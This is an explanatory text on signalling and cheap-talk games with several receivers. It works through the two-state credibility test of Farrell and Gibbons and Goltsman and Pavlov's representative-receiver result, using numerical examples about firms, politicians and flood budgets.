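# Signalling to several receivers at once

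## The game: one informed sender, one signal, several receivers

In game theory, a signalling game models communication between a sender, who knows a fact, and a receiver, who does not. The sender chooses a signal. The receiver sees it, revises her opinion and takes an action that affects them both. The textbook version has one receiver, but real signals often reach several people who want different things. Employers, unions and currency traders, for example, all listen to the same central bank. The theory of signalling to several receivers is about what a sender can credibly convey to such an audience, and how the presence of one receiver changes what another can learn.

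Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, give the example of a firm whose claims about its profits reach both its bond-raters and its union. Only the firm knows whether its profits are high or low. The raters judge how safe its debt is, and the union is about to make a wage demand. In either case, the firm would like the raters to think its profits are high and the union to think they are low. If it spoke to only one of them, it would have no reason to be honest, and the listener would have no reason to believe it. When both read the same statement, however, a lie that helps the firm with one reader hurts it with the other.

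Models of this kind began in corporate finance. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) studied firms in a research race that can show what they know only through disclosures that also help their competitors. In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988), both the capital market and a competing firm observe a firm's financing contract. Farrell and Gibbons extended the idea of a second audience from costly signals to cheap talk, using a model with two states, two receivers and two actions for each receiver.

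### The order of play

The game runs in four steps.

1. Chance determines the state θ, the fact that only the sender will know. The state is also known as the sender's type. Everyone knows the odds in advance, and these odds are the prior.
2. The sender observes θ and chooses one signal m.
3. All the receivers see m and revise their beliefs about θ.
4. The receivers choose their actions a₁, a₂ and so on at the same time, each in her own interest. The game then ends.

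In the simplest models, each receiver's payoff depends only on the state and her own action. The sender's payoff depends on the state and every receiver's action, and is a sum with one term for each receiver: u₁(a₁, θ) + u₂(a₂, θ).

Receivers who share a prior and see the same signal end up with the same belief, because they all update by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. They may still act differently on that belief. Suppose the raters upgrade the firm once they think high profits are more likely than not, while the union presses for a raise only when it puts the chance of high profits above three-quarters, because a mistaken strike would be expensive. If the firm's statement leads both to put that chance at 0.6, the firm gets its upgrade and pays nothing more in wages.

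A message is public here if all receivers see it and know that the others see it too. That knowledge can affect whether a receiver believes the message. A union that thought the firm was talking to it alone would disregard a claim of poor profits. If the union knows that the raters are reading the same claim, it can consider what the firm stood to lose by making it.

A game with several receivers can also reduce to a game with one. If a receiver would take the same action whatever she believed, the sender can ignore her, so Farrell and Gibbons set such cases aside. Kreps and Sobel (1994) give another example in *Signalling*, a handbook survey. The owner of a used car offers a warranty, and two identical buyers see the offer and simultaneously name a price. Competition pushes both bids up to what the car is worth to a buyer who has seen that warranty, so a single imaginary receiver who pays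 that amount can replace the two buyers. A second receiver adds something new when her response to a belief affects the sender differently from the first receiver's.

### Three kinds of signal

How much a signal can convey depends on what ties it to the truth. In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) classifies the main possibilities by whether the sender's payoff depends on the signal itself and whether the set of signals available to him depends on the state.

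Cheap-talk messages are free to send, bind no one and cannot be checked. The message m does not appear in any player's payoff, so it can matter only by changing beliefs. For example, when the firm's chief executive tells an interviewer that it has been a hard year, that is cheap talk, at least if we ignore reputation and the law.

A costly signal enters the sender's payoff, and its cost to him depends on the state. A warranty is an example, since the owner of a bad car expects to pay for more repairs than the owner of a good one.

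Verifiable disclosure limits the signals a sender can choose. A firm with audited accounts can publish or withhold them, but it cannot publish accounts that overstate its profits. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into two traditions: verifiable disclosure, in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie, and cheap talk.

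A firm's choice of accounting convention is easy to mistake for cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons discuss one such choice that puzzled many economists in the 1970s. When prices are rising, a firm that charges the most recent cost of its inventory against sales (last in, first out, or LIFO) reports lower profits than one that charges the oldest cost, and is likely to pay less tax. Yet firms were reluctant to switch to LIFO. A possible reason is that investors see the same profit figure as the tax authority, and firms want investors to see a high one. The two audiences then have opposite effects on the firm, much like the raters and the union. The choice is still not cheap talk, because the tax bill depends directly on the reported figure and not just on what the tax authority believes.

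### Equilibrium and the truth-telling condition

What the sender should say depends on how the receivers will interpret it, and how they should interpret it depends on what he would say in each state. The usual solution is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs that support one another. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, from a graduate course at MIT, gives the definition for one receiver in three parts, and it extends directly to several:

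- In every state, the sender's signal is the best he can choose, given how the receivers respond to each signal.
- After any signal that some type of sender does use, each receiver's action is the best for her given the belief that Bayes' rule produces.
- After a signal that no type uses, each receiver's action is still the best for her given some belief about the state.

Suppose that high and low profits are equally likely, that a firm with high profits always says "high", and that a firm with low profits says "high" one time in three. A listener who hears "high" should put the probability of high profits at (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6), which is 3/4. This probability would be 1 if the low-profit firm never said "high", and would stay at 1/2 if it always did.

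Bayes' rule is undefined after a signal with zero probability, so the third requirement puts almost no restriction on beliefs after such a signal. This is the main reason signalling games tend to have many equilibria. With several receivers, it also allows each to draw a different conclusion from the same zero-probability signal, though models usually assume they all draw the same one.

The signal fully reveals the state in a separating equilibrium and reveals nothing in a pooling equilibrium, where the receivers act on the prior. In a partial pooling equilibrium it reveals some information. With three states, for example, the sender's claims may identify one state but not distinguish between the other two. Randomisation can also produce partial pooling, as when the low-profit firm sometimes says "high". Cheap talk always allows a pooling equilibrium, because the sender has no reason to make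 the signal informative if the receivers ignore it, and they are right to ignore it if it is uninformative.

A separating equilibrium has to pass a test, the truth-telling condition: in no state may the sender gain by sending the signal meant for another. For cheap talk with two states, H and L, write U(H, L) for his payoff when the truth is H and every receiver believes L, and likewise for the other combinations. The condition is then a pair of inequalities:

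U(H, H) ≥ U(H, L) and U(L, L) ≥ U(L, H).

If the firm speaks only to its raters, it fails the second inequality, because it would rather pass for profitable when it is not. If it speaks only to its union, it fails the first. When it speaks publicly, each U is a total over both receivers, and Farrell and Gibbons show that these totals can satisfy both inequalities even when neither receiver's part does so alone. The same test works for other kinds of signal with small changes. For a costly signal, each side of the comparison includes the signal's cost. For verifiable evidence, the analyst leaves out any lie that the sender is unable to tell.

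### Two benchmarks with a single receiver

Much of the work on several receivers proceeds by turning the problem back into one of two older models, each with a single receiver.

The benchmark model of cheap talk is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which the state θ is continuous. In the version that most applications use, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses a number a. The sender would like a to equal θ, while the receiver would like it to equal θ + b, where the constant b is the receiver's bias. Each player loses the square of the distance between a and the number that player prefers.

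If b is zero, the sender can simply report the state, but otherwise exact reports cannot be credible. Suppose b is positive, so that the receiver always wants a higher action than the sender does. If she took exact reports at face value, he would report a state lower than the true one, and she would know it. The sender can therefore credibly reveal only which of several intervals contains the state.

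The cutoffs between intervals follow from two facts. A receiver who learns only that θ lies in a certain interval picks its midpoint plus b. A sender whose state falls exactly on a cutoff must be indifferent between the actions on either side, so the cutoff must lie halfway between those two actions. Put together, these facts make each interval shorter than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the k-th cutoff is at

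k/N + 2k(N − k)b,

a formula that Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, restate for use with two receivers. The top interval has length 1/N − 2(N − 1)b, which must be positive. Allowing for a bias in either direction, N intervals are therefore possible only if

2N(N − 1)|b| < 1.

With b = 0.05, there can be at most three intervals, with cutoffs at about 0.53 and 0.87. With b = 0.1, there can be at most two, divided at 0.7. If |b| is 1/4 or more, even two intervals are impossible, so talk conveys nothing.

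At b = 0.1 the receiver's expected loss is about 0.031 with two intervals, against 0.083 if she learns nothing. If an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with any smaller number, down to a single interval, which is pooling. Crawford and Sobel show, under assumptions that this example satisfies, that before the state is known both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver does better as the two players' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof of the same theorem.

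*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the benchmark for costly signals. A low-type worker is worth 1 to an employer and a high-type worker is worth 2. The employer cannot tell which type a worker is before hiring and pays what she expects the worker to be worth. A worker she believes is the high type therefore earns 1 more than a worker she believes is the low type. Before applying, the worker can acquire education, which does not raise productivity in this example. An amount e of education costs the low type e and the high type e/2.

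Suppose the employer believes that anyone who acquires at least e is the high type and everyone else is the low type. No one then has a reason to choose any amount other than zero or e. The low type stays at zero if 1 > 2 − e, which means e > 1. The high type acquires e if 2 − e/2 > 1, which means e < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the types, and experience will confirm the employer's belief whichever of these thresholds she uses.

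The difference in costs is essential, because if education cost both types the same, both would respond to the wage offer in the same way and the employer would learn nothing from their education. Later writers generalised this requirement as the single-crossing property, which holds, roughly, when a higher type is always more willing than a lower one to send a larger signal in return for a better response. Kreps and Sobel point out that the property does not hold everywhere and is not a natural assumption in models of litigation, for instance.

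Separation in Spence's example can also leave both types worse off than if no one could signal. Without signalling, everyone would earn the average, 2 − q, where q is the share of low types. With separation, the low type earns 1, which is always less than the average. The high type nets 2 − e/2, which is more than the average only if e is below 2q. If low types make up less than half the population, even the lowest e that separates the types is above 2q, so both types lose.

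### What to settle before solving a case

Four features of a case determine which of these tools apply, and the example of the firm with its raters and its union shows how much each feature can matter.

- What kind of signal is it? An interview is cheap talk and a set of audited accounts is verifiable. A large dividend may be a costly signal, if paying it strains a poor firm more than a rich one.
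- Is the sender's payoff a sum over the receivers? It is if a better rating is worth the same to the firm whatever wage it pays. If a poor rating hurts more when wages are also high, because the firm then has to borrow to meet its payroll, the two relationships cannot be valued separately and added up.
- Do the receivers' actions affect one another? Raters who worry about the wage bill must guess what the union will demand. Goltsman and Pavlov note that in such cases the sender's message sets up a further game among the receivers, which may have more than one equilibrium of its own.
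- Do private channels exist? If the firm can brief the raters in confidence, the union has to allow for what they may have heard. When the sender's payoff is not a sum, private messages also make each receiver's inference harder, since what the sender wants her to believe may depend on what he has told someone else.

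## Testing a costless claim when there are two possible states

Whether a firm can credibly tell its union and its raters about its profits depends on four numbers. For each receiver and each state, Farrell and Gibbons measure how much better off the sender is when the receiver believes the truth than when she believes the other state holds. The sender's gains are v₁ in state 1 and v₂ in state 2 with the first receiver, and w₁ and w₂ with the second. If a gain is negative, the sender would rather mislead that receiver in that state.

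Let state 1 be high profits and state 2 low profits. The union accepts a wage freeze if it believes profits are low. Suppose the freeze is worth 2 to the firm when profits are high and 5 when they are low. If the union knows the truth, a firm with high profits loses the freeze, so v₁ = −2, and a firm with low profits gets it, so v₂ = 5. The raters upgrade the firm if they believe profits are high. Suppose an upgrade is worth 5 to the firm when profits are high and 2 when they are low. Then w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −2.

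### The test

The truth-telling condition has one inequality for each state, and with these gains it becomes very short:

- Private talk with the first receiver is credible if v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0.
- Private talk with the second receiver is credible if w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0.
- Public talk is credible if v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

The public condition uses sums because a public lie misleads both receivers at once. Here "credible" means that a separating equilibrium exists.

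A negative gain in just one state makes the claim uninformative in both. If raters were the firm's only audience, the firm would say "high" in either state, and the raters would learn nothing from it.

Farrell and Gibbons count a claim as credible when the gain is zero, reasoning that a sender who has nothing to gain from a lie may as well tell the truth. Battaglini and Makarov, who tested the model in the laboratory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010), require strictly positive gains in private but allow zero in public. The choice matters only when the gain is exactly zero, where the slightest change in the sender's interests could change the result anyway.

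The test compares what happens when each receiver is certain of one state with what happens when she is certain of the other. It therefore does not depend on the prior or the receivers' own payoffs, as long as each receiver would act differently if she knew the state. How likely high profits are, and how sure the union must be before it presses for a raise, determine what the receivers do when they learn nothing, but the test does not use this. It also still works if a receiver has a third action that she takes only when she is unsure.

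### Five cases

Combining the private and public results gives five possible cases.

| Case | Gains with first receiver | Gains with second receiver | Sum | Credible in private | Credible in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (4, 4) | (1, 2) | (5, 6) | With both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (4, 4) | (−3, −1) | (1, 3) | With the first only | Yes |
| Subversion | (4, 4) | (−6, −1) | (−2, 3) | With the first only | No |
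| Mutual discipline | (−2, 5) | (5, −2) | (3, 3) | With neither | Yes |
| No communication | (−2, 5) | (−3, 4) | (−5, 9) | With neither | No |

*A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008), a master's thesis that extends the model, illustrates full communication with someone who tells two friends where an event will take place and has no reason to mislead either of them. Its example of no communication is a job applicant who describes himself as reliable. He wants every employer to believe this whether or not it is true, so addressing more employers does not make his claim more credible.

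In one-sided discipline, the sender would be honest with one receiver but not the other, and his interest in honesty outweighs his interest in deception. Suppose a firm plans to open a shop in one of two towns. Its supplier needs to know which, and the firm gains 4 if the supplier prepares for the right one. A rival wants to open next door, which would cost the firm 3 in the first town and 1 in the second. The firm would never tell the rival its plans in private. But a false public announcement would also send the supplier to the wrong town, so the firm does better to announce the truth, and the rival can believe it.

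Now suppose the rival would cost the firm 6 in the first town. A firm bound for the first town would rather announce the second town and lose the supplier's help than have the rival next door. The announcement is no longer credible, so the supplier loses information she could have had in private, which is called subversion. With the supplier's gains at (4, 4), public talk stays credible as long as neither of the rival's gains is below −4. One-sided discipline therefore lies between full communication and subversion.

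In a similar example, Farrell and Gibbons suppose that a firm can be honest with the capital market but always wants to discourage a potential competitor. The firm's public statements can inform both audiences if it cares more about raising capital, but they inform neither if it cares more about keeping the competitor out.

They also suggest that subversion may explain why some conversations are confidential. Someone who writes a letter of recommendation may be less honest if the candidate will read it, so an employer who knows the candidate will see the letter has less reason to trust its praise. Similarly, if everything said at a summit were public, heads of state might try to please voters at home and tell one another nothing of substance. Farrell and Gibbons offer these as illustrations and do not try to measure the gains in any of them.

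### When two temptations cancel out

Mutual discipline is the most surprising case, because the sender can be honest with both receivers together but not with either alone. The firm facing its union and its raters is an example. If profits are high, the firm loses a wage freeze worth 2 by telling the truth publicly, but gains an upgrade worth 5. If profits are low, it gains a freeze worth 5 and loses an upgrade worth 2. The firm gains 3 overall by telling the truth in either state, so both receivers can believe its statement.

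For this to happen, each receiver's gain must be positive in one state and negative in the other, and the positive state must differ between the receivers. If the sender wanted to mislead the union in both states, only a receiver with whom he would be honest in both states could offset this, which would be one-sided discipline.

Opposing temptations are not enough, however, to make the firm's claim believable. Suppose an upgrade is worth the same amount A in both states, and a wage freeze is worth the same amount B. The sums are then A − B when profits are high and B − A when they are low. Both can be non-negative only if A equals B. Otherwise the firm always makes whichever claim brings the larger gain, and no one believes it.

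The firm needs the upgrade to matter at least as much as the freeze when profits are high, and the freeze to matter at least as much as the upgrade when profits are low. This might be true of a firm that borrows to expand in good years and struggles to meet its payroll in bad ones, but it might not be true of one that would default after a downgrade in a bad year.

The same caution applies to another of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a politician with liberal and conservative constituents. In private, he would tell each group that he is on its side. In public he has to choose, and his choice may reveal what he plans to do. But if he cares only about the number of votes, he will side with the larger group whatever his plans are. For his statement to be credible, the liberals' support must be worth more to him if he plans to govern as a liberal, and the conservatives' support must be worth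 more if he plans to govern as a conservative. This could be true if he needs the group's help to carry out his plans.

### Any number of receivers

The test extends to any number of receivers who all hear the same message. Public talk is credible if the sender's total gain from all the receivers is not negative in either state.

Adding a listener can make a credible claim unreliable. Suppose a potential competitor also reads the firm's statement about its profits. If the competitor learns that profits are high, it will enter the market, which costs the firm 4. If profits are low, the firm plans to leave that market anyway and does not care what the competitor believes. The competitor therefore adds (−4, 0) to the firm's gains from telling the truth, which changes the total from (3, 3) to (−1, 3). A firm with high profits would now claim that they are low, so the union and the raters can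 no longer rely on what it says.

Adding a fourth listener can restore credibility, even if the firm would lie to that listener in private. Suppose shareholders also read the statement, and the firm wants them to believe that profits are high. If their confidence is worth 2 to the firm when profits are high and 1 when they are low, the firm's gains from telling them the truth are (2, −1). The total across all four listeners becomes (1, 2), so the statement is credible again.

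McLean gives an example in which a claim needs two extra audiences to be credible. A politician running for re-election plans either to raise social spending (state 1) or to cut it (state 2). The voters want more spending, so he would always promise it, and his gains with them are (10, −10). Foreign investors and the European Union both want a tight budget. He has reasons to be honest with both, and his gains with each are (1, 6).

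If only the voters and the investors are listening, the total is (11, −4), and he cannot credibly say what he plans. The same is true if only the voters and the EU are listening. When all three are listening, the total is (12, 2), and he can. McLean calls this two-sided discipline.

Two audiences can both be in the voters' position, each believing the sender only when both of the others hear the claim too, although she writes, without giving a proof, that they cannot. For example, three receivers might have gains of (−5, 10), (4, −5) and (2, 1). The totals for the pairs are (−1, 5), (−3, 11) and (6, −4), and each includes a negative number, so public talk to any two receivers fails. The total for all three is (1, 6), so public talk to the whole group is credible. Only the third receiver would believe the sender in private, so the first two are both in the voters' position. Testing receivers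 in pairs can therefore give the wrong answer about the whole group.

An audience's make-up matters more than its size. Doubling every group's importance to the sender would double each total without changing its sign. But if only the voters' importance doubled, McLean's total would become (22, −8), and the politician would lose his credibility.

### Why two honest conversations stay honest in public

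The five cases leave out one combination, mutual subversion, in which the sender could inform each receiver in private but not both together. Farrell and Gibbons's first proposition rules it out. If private talk is credible with both receivers, then v₁, v₂, w₁ and w₂ are all non-negative. The sums v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are then non-negative as well, so public talk is credible too. The reverse does not hold, because a sum can be non-negative when one of its parts is negative.

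The proof relies on the sender's payoff being a sum over the receivers. It also relies on there being two states and a sender who does not randomise, because then the only way to be informative is to reveal the state, and any two informative private conversations must contain the same information. Goltsman and Pavlov point out that mutual subversion becomes possible if the sender can make statements that the receivers can verify. McLean shows that it can also happen with cheap talk if there are three states.

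With three states, the sender may be able to reveal one state to each receiver in private and leave the other two grouped together, with a different grouping for each receiver. McLean's example is an organiser looking for sponsors. In one version, everyone agrees that the city should do something about homelessness, but only the organiser knows whether the project will be a ban on begging in the inner city, a move to shelters, or job training. Both sponsors accept the shelters, but the strict sponsor likes the ban and would fight the training, while the lenient sponsor likes the training and would fight the ban.

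McLean gives only the signs of the organiser's gains. The following numbers fit them.

| Project | Gain with strict sponsor | Gain with lenient sponsor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Shelters | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Training | −5 | 2 | −3 |

Each sponsor prepares for one project. If she prepares for the wrong one, she neither helps nor harms the organiser. Suppose the three projects are equally likely. A sponsor who prepares for the right project gains 3 if it is the shelters, 2 if it is the training and 1 if it is the ban.

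In private, the organiser can credibly tell the strict sponsor whether the project is the ban. If it is not, she prepares for the shelters, since being ready for them is worth more to her than being ready for the training. An organiser who plans the training then gets 0 from her instead of −5, and would not do better by claiming to plan the ban. Similarly, he can credibly tell the lenient sponsor whether the project is the training.

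In public, none of the possible ways of revealing something works:

- If he reveals all three projects, or only whether it is the ban, an organiser who plans the ban gets −3 for admitting it. He would get 0 by denying it.
- If he reveals only whether it is the training, an organiser who plans the training has the same reason to lie.
- If he reveals only whether it is the shelters, both sponsors respond to "not the shelters" by preparing for the training. An organiser who does plan the training again gets −3, and would rather say "shelters" and get 0.

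McLean's example is therefore correct, but it depends on more than the signs of the gains. Suppose the strict sponsor instead gains 2 from being ready for the ban and 1 from being ready for the training. If she hears "not the shelters", she now prepares for the ban, while the lenient sponsor still prepares for the training. The organiser gets 2 from whichever sponsor has guessed right and nothing from the other. He no longer has a reason to lie, so he can say in public whether the project is the shelters. McLean includes a condition on the sponsors' choices to rule this out. With three states, then, the prior and the receivers' payoffs can affect what is credible.

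Part of Farrell and Gibbons's result still holds with three states. McLean shows that if the sender can reveal the same one of the three states to each receiver in private, he can also reveal it in public. The reasoning works for any grouping of any number of states. If the same grouping is credible with both receivers in private, each will respond to a public message as she would to a private one. A lie would not help the sender with either of them, so it would not help him with both together. The argument does not apply when the grouping that is credible with one receiver differs from the grouping that is credible with the other, because the two groupings do not share a single set of messages.

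Mutual subversion can be impossible even when there are more than two states. Goltsman and Pavlov find that it cannot occur in their version of Crawford and Sobel's model, where the state varies continuously. In that model, the sender can inform a receiver in private only if her bias is small, and the average of two small biases is also small.

### Partial information

With more than two states, public talk can also fall between discipline and subversion. Suppose the sender's gains are (4, 4, 4) with one receiver and (1, −1, −6) with another. In private, he would reveal every state to the first receiver but could not reveal any to the second. The sums are (5, 3, −2), so he cannot reveal all three states in public. He can still reveal whether the state is 1 if both receivers respond to "not state 1" by acting as if it were state 2. The first receiver then learns less than she would in private,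 and the second learns more. Farrell and Gibbons conclude that one-sided discipline and subversion are sharply distinct only when there are two states.

Public talk can be informative even when the sum is negative in every state. McLean constructs an example with five states, but four are enough. Suppose the sender's gains are (2, −5, 2, −5) with the first receiver and (−5, 2, −5, 2) with the second, so that every sum is −3. He says only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. The first receiver then prepares for state 1 or state 3 accordingly, and the second for state 2 or state 4. If the sender tells the truth, one receiver prepares for the true state and the other for the wrong one, so he gets 2. If he lies, both prepare for the wrong state and he gets 0.

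The sums in the table of projects, like those in the two-state test, measure the value of revealing the state completely. To test a vaguer statement, the analyst must work out what each receiver would do after each message and then add up the sender's payoffs from those actions.

A failed test does not rule out all communication, because the sender may randomise. Goltsman and Pavlov note that some information can be conveyed publicly even in the "no communication" case. In the equilibria they describe, one type of sender sometimes reveals himself and sometimes sends a vaguer message, which the other type always sends. After the vague message, one receiver is indifferent between her two actions, and she randomises too.

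A small change to the firm's payoffs illustrates this. Its gains with the union stay at (−2, 5), but an upgrade is now worth 4 when profits are high and 6 when they are low. The gains with the raters are then (4, −6), and the sums are (2, −1). The firm cannot credibly reveal its profits to either receiver in private, or to both in public. Suppose the prior probability of high profits is 2/3. As before, the raters upgrade the firm if they think high profits are more likely than not, and the union presses for a raise only if it thinks the probability of high profits is above 3/4.

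In one equilibrium, a firm with low profits always says "no comment", and a firm with high profits says "high" half the time and "no comment" the other half. After "no comment", the probability of high profits is (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/3), or 1/2. The union then accepts a freeze, and the raters, who are indifferent, upgrade the firm half the time.

A firm with high profits gets 4 − 2 = 2 if it says "high". If it says "no comment", it gets half of 4 from the raters and nothing from the union, which is also 2, so it is willing to randomise between the two. A firm with low profits gets 5 − 3 = 2 if it says "no comment", because it gains 5 from the union and loses half of 6 with the raters. It would get 0 by saying "high", so only a firm with high profits says it. The word is therefore completely reliable, although the firm could not reveal its profits every time.

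### Common mistakes

- It is a mistake to test each audience alone and treat the results as the answer for public talk. The union and the raters would each disbelieve the firm in private, but they can believe it together. The supplier would believe the firm in private, but may not be able to when the rival is listening.
- Gains should be added across receivers and never across states. In the example of subversion, the four gains are 4, 4, −6 and −1, which add up to 1, yet the announcement is not credible. Weighting the states by their probabilities does not help. Even if the firm is 90% likely to choose the second town, a firm that has chosen the first already knows it when it makes the announcement, and it would lie.
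- Public statements are not always more credible than private ones. With two states, a public statement is certain to be credible if the sender would be honest with every listener in private. If he would be honest with only some of them, the others may discipline him or may give him a reason to lie. Even when he could speak credibly in public, he may prefer to say nothing.

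## How precise a costless claim can be when the state varies by degree

With only two states, a sender who does not randomise reveals either the state or nothing. But many facts vary by degree, and listeners may believe a rough statement about such a fact when they would not believe an exact figure. Goltsman and Pavlov extend Crawford and Sobel's model to two receivers to work out how rough the statement has to be.

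Suppose a civil servant has assessed the risk of flooding along a river, and the governments of two regions on its banks are each about to set a budget for flood defences. The risk θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the budgets a₁ and a₂ are on the same scale. The civil servant thinks each budget should equal θ. Region i, with a bias of bᵢ, wants to spend θ + bᵢ. Losses are again squared distances:

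- The civil servant loses (a₁ − θ)² + (a₂ − θ)².
- Region i loses (aᵢ − θ − bᵢ)².

Goltsman and Pavlov prove that he can tell each region in private exactly what he could tell it if the other did not exist, because his loss is a sum over the regions and neither region cares about the other's budget. This result does not carry over to public statements.

### How two receivers become one

A public statement leaves both regions with the same belief. If q is the value of θ they now expect, region 1 spends q + b₁ and region 2 spends q + b₂. The civil servant can therefore raise or lower both budgets together, but they always differ by b₂ − b₁.

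His loss is (q + b₁ − θ)² + (q + b₂ − θ)². If b̄ stands for the average bias, (b₁ + b₂)/2, this can be rewritten as

2(q + b̄ − θ)² + (b₁ − b₂)²/2.

The second term does not contain q, so nothing he says can affect it. The first term is twice what he would lose with a single region whose bias was b̄. He therefore ranks public statements as he would if he were talking only to that region, which Goltsman and Pavlov call the representative receiver. The cutoffs between his possible statements are the same as in the one-receiver game with bias b̄.

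For example, let the biases be 0.3 and 0. Their average is 0.15, so he can say only whether the risk is below or above 0.8. After "below 0.8" the regions expect a risk of 0.4 and spend 0.7 and 0.4. After "above 0.8" they expect 0.9 and spend 1.2 and 0.9. If the risk is exactly 0.8, he loses 0.01 + 0.16 after the first claim and 0.16 + 0.01 after the second, so he is indifferent, as he must be at a cutoff.

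### What the result assumes

The derivation relies on the sender's payoff being a sum, and on a given error causing him the same loss whichever receiver makes it. Goltsman and Pavlov prove the result for any loss, squared or not, that rises at an increasing rate with distance, as long as the sender applies the same loss function to both receivers and the receivers share one of their own. His total loss then depends only on how far the midpoint of the two actions is from θ.

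If the sender puts weights λ and 1 − λ on two squared losses, one for each receiver, the representative receiver has the weighted average bias λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂. With other loss functions, this holds only if the sender cares equally about both receivers.

In a footnote to their 2008 working paper, Goltsman and Pavlov extend the quadratic version to any number of receivers. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the representative receiver's bias is the weighted average b̄ = Σwᵢbᵢ, because

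Σwᵢ(q + bᵢ − θ)² = (q + b̄ − θ)² + Σwᵢ(bᵢ − b̄)².

The last term measures how spread out the biases are. Disagreement among the receivers lowers the sender's payoff but does not make his statements less precise.

The same algebra applies when a sender has one receiver and does not know her bias. Goltsman and Pavlov note that if her bias is equally likely to be b₁ or b₂, he talks as he would to the two receivers in public. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) contains a similar result about an expert who advises a principal. How far their interests diverge depends on demand, which the expert does not observe. With quadratic losses, the expert communicates as if the conflict were certain to equal its expected value.

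### Why opposite biases allow an exact report

If the biases are equal and opposite, their average is zero and the civil servant can report the risk exactly. Suppose they are 0.5 and −0.5, so that neither region would learn anything in private. If he tells the truth, the budgets are θ + 0.5 and θ − 0.5, and he loses 0.25 on each. If he overstates the risk by Δ, he loses

(Δ + 0.5)² + (Δ − 0.5)² = 0.5 + 2Δ².

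Overstating or understating the state makes the sender worse off. A small overstatement moves one budget closer to what he wants and the other further away, and the harm is only slightly larger than the benefit. The gap widens as the lie grows. The same is true if the biases are 5 and −5.

Even with an exact report, he loses 0.5 at every level of risk, because one region always overspends and the other always underspends. More generally, he loses b₁² + b₂² on average because of the biases, whatever he says and however he says it. Communication can reduce only the additional loss from the regions' uncertainty, which is at most 1/12 for each region.

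The civil servant's statements can be useful even if the biases do not balance exactly, because a small imbalance only makes them slightly vaguer. With an average bias of 0.01, he can still distinguish seven intervals, and each region's expected loss is about 0.003, compared with 0.083 if it learned nothing. In the two-state example, where an upgrade and a wage freeze were each worth a fixed amount, any difference between the two amounts made the firm's claim worthless.

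### The five cases again

In the one-receiver game, communication is possible only if the bias is smaller than 1/4 in absolute value. We classify an audience of two by applying this threshold to b₁ and b₂ for private talk and to b̄ for public talk. The table gives an example of each case. A number in the last three columns means the sender can say whether the state is below or above it.

| Case | b₁ | b₂ | b̄ | First receiver in private | Second receiver in private | Both in public |
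|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication with both | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| One-sided discipline | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Exact state | Nothing | 0.9 |
| Subversion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.7 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mutual discipline | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | Nothing | Nothing | 0.7 |
| No communication | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Mutual discipline requires biases that are large, opposite in direction and similar in size. With biases of −0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.3 and the sender can convey no information, although the receivers disagree more than in the table's example of mutual discipline.

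One-sided discipline is less favourable to the first receiver than it was with two states, where a credible public statement gave her all the information she could have got in private. In the table, she would learn the exact state in private but learns only whether it is below or above 0.9 in public, so the second receiver gains partly at her expense.

### Adding receivers and changing their weights

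Suppose the civil servant cares equally about three regions, whose biases are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. In private, he could tell the first two nothing, and could tell the third only whether the risk is below or above 0.3. But the average bias is zero, so he can tell all three the exact risk in public.

Now a fourth region with a bias of 0.4 joins the audience. The average rises to 0.1, so the most he can now say is whether the risk is below or above 0.7:

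| Statement | Expected risk | Budgets | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.75, 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.25, 0.55, 0.75, 1.25 | 0.95 |

A risk of 0.7 is halfway between the two average budgets, so the cutoff is in the right place.

The fourth region has the same bias as the first, so adding it has the same effect as doubling the first region's weight. Doubling every region's weight would change nothing, as in the two-state test. A thousand regions with a bias of 0.3 would learn nothing, just like one such region.

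A single newcomer makes little difference in a large audience. If a region with a bias of 0.4 joined a hundred equally important regions whose biases averaged zero, the average would rise to only 0.004, and the civil servant could still distinguish 11 intervals.

The weights a sender puts on his receivers can offset their unequal biases. Suppose one region has a bias of 0.1 and another −0.3. With equal weights the average is −0.1, and he can say only whether the risk is below or above 0.3. If he cares three times as much about the first region, the weighted average is zero and he can report the risk exactly.

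A receiver's weight can also depend on what she has already learned from others. *Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) studies players who each see one signal, which is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, and then report it to others. The more signals a receiver already has, the less one more report changes her action, and the less weight the sender gives her. If k players, including the sender, report truthfully to a receiver, a false report from the sender would move her action by 1/(k + 3) on average.

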